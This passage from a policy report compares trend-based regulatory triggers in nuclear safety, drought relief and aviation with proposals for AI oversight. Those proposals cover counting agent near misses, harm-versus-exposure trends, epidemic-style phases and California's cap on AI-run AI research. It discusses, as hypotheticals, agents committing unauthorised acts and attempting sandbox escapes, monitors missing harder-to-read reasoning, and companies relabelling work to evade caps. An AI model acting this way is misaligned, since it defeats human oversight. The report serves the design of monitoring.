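The NRC's monitoring can also miss a severe problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The acid had been corroding the lid for years while the plant's indicators were green. One of them measures coolant leaks, but this leak was too small to come near its threshold. Nobody was hurt. The NRC had the power to look for this kind of gradual failure, but neither its indicators nor its inspectors detected it in time.

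Indicators can also affect behaviour. The scram count includes manual shutdowns, so an operator close to the white threshold has a reason to hesitate before shutting down the reactor. The NRC accepts this risk because, if manual scrams were left out, a plant could improve its score by shutting down by hand just before the automatic system did.

### Drought and emergency loans

US farmers can apply for low-interest emergency loans if the Secretary of Agriculture designates their county as a disaster area. The ordinary designation process is slow. According to the State of Wyoming's *How is a drought disaster declared*, it ends with national officials reviewing a report of local losses and preparing a letter for the Secretary to sign.

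In 2012 the Farm Service Agency's *Disaster Designation Process* (2012) added a much faster route for drought. It relies on the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map on which government and university scientists grade dryness from D0 (abnormally dry) to D4 (exceptional drought). The grades compare each place with its own past, so a normal summer in Arizona does not count as a drought. According to the text in LegalFix's *Secretarial disaster area determination and notification process*, the Secretary will designate a county in either of two situations:

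- Part of the county has been at D2 (severe drought) for at least eight consecutive weeks of the growing season.
- Part of the county has reached D3 (extreme drought) or worse at any time in the growing season.

Nobody has to prove a loss first, and the Farm Service Agency calls the result "nearly automatic". The USDA, the agency's parent department, designated 1,016 counties in 26 states as natural disaster areas on the day the rule took effect. The rule is still in use. The Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Designates Multiple States as Natural Disaster Areas Due to Severe Drought* (2026) describes new designations in five states in May 2026.

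Extreme drought qualifies a county at once, but severe drought (D2) has to last. This filters out brief dry spells, but farmers in a county that stays at D2 must wait at least eight weeks for help. The rule also excludes some counties arbitrarily. A county that spends seven weeks at D2, improves to D1 for a week and then returns to D2 for another seven does not qualify by this route, though its farmers can still use the ordinary one.

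The rule also produces false alarms, because drought in one corner of a county qualifies the whole county. These do little harm, since the agency still reviews every loan application for losses, security and ability to repay. Congress has since tied more money to nearly the same thresholds. According to the Farm Service Agency (2025), a county's drought losses in 2023 and 2024 qualified for a programme worth about $16 billion, which also covers other disasters, only if the county had reached D3 or spent eight weeks at D2. This gives farmers more reason to dispute where the mapmakers draw a line, but farmers do not draw it themselves, whereas device manufacturers choose their own baselines.

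### Near misses in aviation

US pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send NASA confidential reports of anything that went wrong or nearly did. NASA has run this Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA does not use them to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

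Analysts can find recurring hazards in these reports, such as a confusing runway sign that several crews have misread, and warn the FAA or an airport. But no number of reports obliges anyone to act. NASA also cautions that the number of reports of a problem shows only the minimum number of times it happened. Reporting is voluntary, and a well-publicised accident may prompt many more people to report. Reports could double because the danger has doubled or because workers have become more conscientious about reporting, so a legal threshold on the count would penalise honest reporting.

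On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined older records. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In that period, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, more than two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Voluntary reports had described similar encounters since 2011.

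The FAA had a consistent measure of close encounters and a known number of flights, but no rule stating how many close encounters were too many or what had to happen when the airport reached that number. Investigators did the calculation only after the crash.

### Which of these conditions AI lacks

The table sets the aviation reports beside the four systems that act on trends.

| System | Quantity | Denominator | Threshold | Required response |
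|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 88 (devices) | Minor incidents and expected side effects | Usually devices sold or in use | Significant rise above the expected rate, with an unacceptable risk | Report and corrective action |
| Medicine signals | Reports of one reaction to one drug | All reports about that drug | Commonly at least twice the share for other drugs | Expert review |
| Reactor scrams | Unplanned scrams in four quarters | 7,000 critical hours | 3.0, 6.0 and 25.0 | Closer oversight at each level |
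| Drought designation | Weekly drought grade | None, since each place is compared with its past | Eight weeks at D2, or any time at D3 | Designation, which opens access to loans |
| Aviation reports | Voluntary accounts | None | None | None |

A trend trigger needs a stable measure, and AI has few. A scram in 2026 is the same kind of event as one in 2013. But an AI company's count of blocked actions depends on what it forbids its agents to do and how strict its monitor is, and the company may change both with each new model. Bommasani and colleagues describe the science of AI evaluation as immature and advise policymakers to plan for replacing whole metrics as well as updating thresholds. Nuclear regulators also replace metrics. In January 2025, the NRC replaced its indicator for warning sirens with a count of long failures of emergency facilities. Its other indicators stayed the same, whereas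 AI companies have had to abandon most of a set of tests at once when their models became too capable for them.

Exposure is easier to measure because AI companies already count tasks, users and agents' actions, and could give regulators the figures. But a rate-based indicator like the one for scrams would have stayed green for the agent in the first section, whose unauthorised acts grew only as fast as its use. A rate is enough for reactors because their number cannot double every quarter, but an AI regulator would also need to track the total number of unauthorised acts.

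AI also has no agreed baseline. The NRC could study years of records from about 100 broadly similar reactors, and the Drought Monitor draws on decades of weather data. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they have published comparable figures on misbehaviour or human review for a few months at most. No one knows whether current levels are safe. If a regulator flagged only the worst company each year, it would miss a decline that all of them shared. Comparing each year's results with a fixed figure from 2026 would reveal that decline, even if the 2026 level was not known to be safe.

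No AI law yet requires a specific response when a trend reaches a level set by someone other than the company. Existing systems suggest that the severity of the response should depend on how well officials understand the threshold. The NRC ties its strongest responses to calculated risk, but it was able to start with a line that only separated unusual reactors from ordinary ones, because crossing that line usually leads to no more than an extra inspection. The drought rule can use a crude trigger for the same reason. A rule that made an AI company stop training a model when an indicator reached a certain level would need much stronger evidence about what that level meant.

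## What trend triggers have been proposed for AI, and would they work?

None of the main proposals for AI is a complete trend trigger, meaning a rule that requires a report or a response when a measured quantity changes by a set amount or passes a set level. Researchers have mostly worked on how to measure harm from AI over time. California officials have proposed a response, which would let the state limit how much AI research a company hands to AI whenever the state judged the risk unacceptable.

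### Counting near misses and minor incidents

One proposal would lower the bar for event reports so that an authority also hears about small failures and can add them up. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase worked towards such a regime in a 2025 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the pair count near misses as incidents and want every report to have the same fields: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. An official could then count how many agents had opened blocked folders this year and compare the figure with last year's.

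Abraham and colleagues would extend Article 73 of the EU AI Act to every type of incident, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. Companies have little reason to report failures that nobody else noticed, so Abraham and colleagues suggest giving liability protection or credit for good faith to companies that voluntarily report near misses.

Near misses are useful because they are common. The developer in the fourth section saw 10 attempts a month to leave its sandbox, and one attempt in 2,000 succeeded. If attempts doubled to 20 a month and occurred independently, a regulator with a quarterly count would see about 60 where it expected 30, and would almost certainly notice. A regulator told only about successful escapes would have about a 3% chance of receiving any report that quarter.

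Thousands of separate reports would overwhelm the regulator, though. Sidhu and colleagues observe that checking the alerts from companies' own monitors is already a significant burden and will probably become a larger one. Detecting a trend requires only totals, so a company could report serious events one at a time and send a quarterly count of the rest. Counting would also protect privacy. A full account of a near miss may contain a user's messages, and researchers have studied ways to re-identify people in data without names, whereas a count reveals nothing about any one person.

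The company would also have to report the number of tasks, which Dixon and Frase's fields do not clearly include. It would have to keep its definitions fixed, since wider permissions would lower the count even if the agent's behavior stayed the same. Some definitions will have to change, however. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other", but that each revision breaks the comparison with earlier years. Counting under both the old and new definitions for a year would reduce this problem.

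Even good counts would not by themselves require anyone to act. US aviation had years of records of close encounters near Reagan National Airport, but no rule for how many should prompt action.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues use public data to try to find out whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous or only more widely used. They adapt a template that doctors use to frame questions about treatments, and ask how many harmful events happen in each period among certain subjects with some opportunity to come to harm. For self-driving cars, they ask how many crashes involving injury or damage happen per million miles on US public roads each year.

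The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two periods, and grades the evidence for each estimate:

- Tier 1 is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that the law requires.
- Tier 2 is an estimate that combines partial sources, such as surveys and figures on web traffic.
- Tier 3 is a plausible range from experts.
- Tier 4 is no estimate at all, because the experts cannot agree or their highest figure is more than 100 times their lowest.

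The weaker of the two grades determines the confidence in the result. The number of harms recorded in incident databases is a minimum for the true number.

The method divides harm by exposure to get a rate. It then sorts each question by whether the rate and the exposure rose or fell, and suggests a response.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rises | Escalating: investigate urgently and consider regulation | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
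| Harm rate falls | Mitigating: keep watching in case safeguards fail | Receding: continue present measures |

Their main case study measures how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users came for support. No source counts such conversations, so the researchers built a Tier 2 estimate. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published comparisons of how its models responded. The researchers inferred from these comparisons that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied the 0.15% share and these rates to all chatbots, whose weekly US users they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

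| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Undesirable share | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The label is therefore "Mitigating", although about 1.6 million more conversations went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues say that the label does not measure the amount of harm and should always appear beside the estimates.

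They also calculate how certain the label is. They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then randomly draw many possible values within roughly those limits. By their formulas, the undesirable share falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. They count only the difference, a little under 70%, as evidence of a direction. The published result is 58.6% "Mitigating", 9.8% "Escalating" and 31.6% "Unclassifiable".

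The estimate uses poor data carefully, and its weakest point is the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Most of the publicised deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that agree with their users, and the estimate does not measure those apps separately. It also depends on one company, OpenAI, choosing to publish its data. Publishing percentages protects users' privacy, but outsiders cannot check which responses OpenAI judged undesirable without reading some very private conversations.

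The method works better where the law requires companies to report. US regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. They give this case a 91% chance of being Mitigating. They declined to classify AI-aided break-ins at large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Attackers do not announce their attempts, so nobody knows how many there are.

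The researchers say that analyzing one question takes an hour or two. An authority that asked one question every quarter for each of the 24 kinds of risk in a widely used classification from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would spend 100 to 200 hours a year on analysis. Getting companies to supply the data would take more work than the analysis.

### Rates or totals?

The hypothetical agent in the first section is a hard test of this method, because its rate of unauthorised acts stays flat while its use grows 256-fold.

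The paper gives two answers. Its simple grid produces the misleading "Mitigating" label described in the seventh section. Its probabilistic version treats any change of less than about 5% as flat, and any case with a flat trend as "Unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues state that the two versions match once the analyst removes the uncertainty and the 5% margin, but they don't match for an exactly constant rate, because the formula still counts zero change as flat. Adding uncertainty doesn't fix this, because the rate would then rise in half of the draws and fall in the other half, and the method gives no weight to an even split.

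"Unclassifiable" misleads too, because it suggests that data are missing, when the company has a perfect log.

A regulator could instead track the total number of unauthorised acts, but a total doesn't account for how many tasks the agents performed. Suppose one company's agents commit 1,000 unauthorised acts in a billion tasks, and another's commit 500 in 10 million. The first company has the higher total, although its agents commit such acts one-fiftieth as often per task. A customer choosing between the companies needs the rate, but someone deciding whether a company has enough reviewers needs the total, because reviewers have to deal with every act however many tasks went well.

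The method can combine the two if the analyst asks about the reviewers. Suppose the company employs one reviewer, who works 160 hours a month and spends an hour on each act.

| Question | After one year | After two years | Simple grid | Probabilistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the agent's tasks, how many unauthorised acts happen per month? | 320 in 160 million | 5,120 in 2.56 billion | Mitigating | Unclassifiable |
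| Among the unauthorised acts, how many does nobody review per month? | 160 of 320 | 4,960 of 5,120 | Escalating | Escalating |

The same log gives a reassuring or an alarming answer depending on the question, so a law that relied on the method would have to specify which questions to ask.

It would also have to set the comparison period. A company that compared each quarter only with the one before could keep a slow rise within the 5% margin, as with the skin rashes in the previous section. Comparing with a fixed starting year would reveal the rise, but not a spike that began and ended within one period, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

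### Declaring a phase, as in an epidemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used phases such as acceleration and decline to decide what to do while case counts were incomplete. Abraham and colleagues propose phases for AI harms. They describe six:

- no evidence that the harm has occurred;
- rare occurrence;
- rapid expansion, in which incidents grow faster than use;
- "endemic and unmitigated", meaning persistently common;
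- "endemic and mitigated", meaning persistent but less frequent and less severe;
- rare and mitigated.

One procedure starts from news reports in the AI Incident Database. It corrects for late reports and adjusts for exposure. Where publicity distorts the figures, it also adjusts for public attention, for example by using the number of Google searches. It then compares the current level of a harm with its own average and checks whether the level has risen over the last three months. These two results suggest which phase the harm is in.

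The response would depend on the phase. Authorities would only monitor harms that are absent or rare, but would immediately investigate those that are expanding rapidly or are endemic and unmitigated. If a type of harm crossed a set threshold, stricter reporting duties and closer supervision could follow. This is the closest either monitoring paper comes to a trend trigger.

The researchers tested the procedure on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision. Phases based on the news matched phases based on the official reports in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that a panel of experts should declare phases after reviewing the data, instead of relying on a formula applied to news reports.

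Their demonstration of expert judgement is less convincing than their test of the formula. From the incident reports, they identified three turning points in California in hindsight: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. They concede that these were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe. A panel that made the same assumption about AI agents would rule out in advance a decline in safety, which is one of the things a trend trigger should detect.

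Their second case covers 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the software, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. This suggests adjusted data could give an earlier warning, though the researchers had three later years of data to help them identify the rise. To measure exposure, they counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given to deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a loose guide to how many people make deepfakes.

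Under the full set of rules, the period after 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice is reasonable, but the label determines the response, and a company or ministry that disliked a panel's decision would attack the use of judgement in choosing it.

A trend trigger could give a duty to whoever is able to act, even when the trend doesn't identify who is to blame. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the authorities knew which company to contact, and Uber suspended its tests. Nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. Yet the researchers found that the risk from deepfakes fell sharply after TikTok, which had not made them but controlled a place where they spread, changed its policy in August 2020.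 Broad measures such as the EU AI Act brought no measurable improvement.

The phase model would not catch the hypothetical agent. The agent's unauthorised acts never grow faster than its use, so it would never enter rapid expansion.

### California's plan to measure and limit AI research by AI

California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state cap the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research, alongside the quarterly figures on computing power described in the seventh section. The cap is meant to control recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

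Computing power is a sensible thing to measure. It is expensive, so companies already track it, and a regulator could compare their figures with electricity or cloud bills. Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads is closer to the real concern, but Anthropic's own models produce the ratings.

The figures would depend on definitions, though, and Wiblin's worry about relabelled work is realistic. Suppose a company uses 4% of its computing power to run agents that plan experiments, and 30% to run the experiments those agents launch. It could report 4% or 34%, depending on whether it counted the experiments. If a researcher clicked "approve" before each batch, the company might call the experiments human research.

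A share can mislead in the same way as the agent's rate, because it can stay constant while the total grows. If the state capped the share at 25% and a company doubled its computing power every year, the company could double its AI-run research every year without exceeding the cap. After two years it would be doing four times as much, perhaps with the same number of people supervising, so the state would need to track both the share and the total.

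The plan would let officials decide when the risk had become unacceptable, which suits a subject where nobody knows the right threshold. But officials could easily put off using this power. They might wait each quarter for clearer evidence, and a company could argue that nothing had changed since the previous quarter, when officials did not act.

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be clear about their goal before they design a threshold. If California wants to slow AI progress, a limit on the total computing power used for AI-run research would do more than a limit on AI's share of research computing. If it wants people to stay in control, it could tie the limit to a test of supervision. For instance, a company could let AI use more than a quarter of its research computing only while its reviewers caught at least nine in ten of the faults planted by an outside evaluator. Nobody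 has shown that nine in ten is the right figure either, but a company that failed the test could train more reviewers instead of halting research.

The plan includes such evaluators. Wiblin, who supports the plan, reports that the state would license them, that they would have full access to staff and information, and that officials would see their findings unredacted. An evaluator could notice that a company had changed a definition or chosen a flattering baseline, which a regulator reading a quarterly form might miss. There are not yet enough qualified evaluators to do this at every company.

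The legislature may also leave the cap out. When Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the new laws in court, perhaps by arguing that they restrict free speech or reach beyond the state's borders. Timing is another obstacle. A law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would take effect when signed but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only simple majorities but would take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin thinks AI could be doing essentially all of this research by the summer of 2027, which would make January 2028 too late. Critics who doubt that a runaway acceleration is near would see less reason to hurry.

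Congress is considering the same risk. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. The category alone does not specify what a company should measure or when it should stop.

### Measuring human influence over institutions

Proposals for trend triggers are least developed for society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people still have, but a trigger would also need a specific quantity to track, a level that sets it off and a required response. California's recommendations do not help here. They cover only catastrophic risk and leave out job losses and automated discrimination, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

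The benefits agency in the sixth section shows what such a trigger might look like. In the form that Mengesha and colleagues use, the question could be how many appeals against refusals no officer reads each year. Suppose there are 40,000 appeals every year. Officers leave 4,000 unread in year 7 and 36,000 in year 8, when AI starts to decide appeals.

The simple grid correctly gives "Escalating", because the share of unread appeals has jumped from 10% to 90%. The probabilistic version gives "Unclassifiable", because the number of appeals has not changed and the formula cannot classify a case in which either trend is flat. Courts, schools and ministries often have steady workloads, so this problem would occur regularly. The analyst could easily fix it by reporting the trend that did move.

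Parliament could then set a threshold. For example, if officers read fewer than half of the appeals, the agency would have to explain this to a committee and show that it could run for a month without the system. Nobody would need to prove that any one decision or supplier had caused the change.

The agency could satisfy the rule without restoring real control. Two officers could sign off all 40,000 appeals by handling about 90 each a day, or one every five minutes. The agency could test the officers by adding fictitious appeals with known errors to their work and counting how many they caught, as a software company could do with its code reviewers. Counting how often officers overrule the system would not show whether they had real control, because a falling number would be as ambiguous as the falling number of corrections at Anthropic.

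Outside a single agency, it is hard to find any data. Mengesha and colleagues explain that slow, scattered harms are the least likely to reach a public database. They imagine a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. For such harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies. Surveys could also record whether people managed to get a human to reconsider a decision, which no incident report would show.

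### Which gradual failures the proposals would catch

The table matches each kind of gradual change with the proposal most likely to reveal it.

| Gradual change | Most likely to reveal it | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Agents commit more small unauthorised acts | Counts of near misses | The number of tasks and a fixed definition of "unauthorised" |
| People review less of what AI produces | Harm and exposure trends | A question about unreviewed work |
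| AI takes over AI research | California's computing figures | A firm definition, and totals as well as shares |
| Models' reasoning becomes harder to read | None | Regular tests of what monitors miss |
| A company loosens its own rules | None | A comparison with the original rules |
| A harm starts to grow faster than use | Phase declarations | An exposure figure and someone able to respond |
| Chatbots leave more users with false beliefs | Harm and exposure trends | Yearly figures from the chatbot companies |
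| An agency hands its decisions to AI | Measures of human influence | Proof that officers still exercise judgement |
| Many institutions come to depend on AI at once | None | Figures from all of them and a way to combine them |

Two of the three gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI already publishes how well Astra can control its written reasoning compared with its predecessor. A regulator could require that comparison for every new model, against a fixed older one, and send in an evaluator when the result worsened by a set amount. Comparing company rules over time needs no new data, because SB 53 already makes large developers publish each material change to their safety frameworks. Cal OES staff would have to compare the latest version with the first.

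Widespread dependence is harder to measure because institutions have no common unit. Combining unread appeals, unreviewed code and automated newspaper articles would require weights that nobody could defend, and the average could stay steady even if the situation worsened sharply in the courts while it improved in hospitals. A government could avoid the weights by asking every institution the same question each year, such as how long it could keep working if its AI systems were switched off. The answers would show how many institutions were losing the ability to work without AI, but not whether people still had influence over the institutions that kept that ability.
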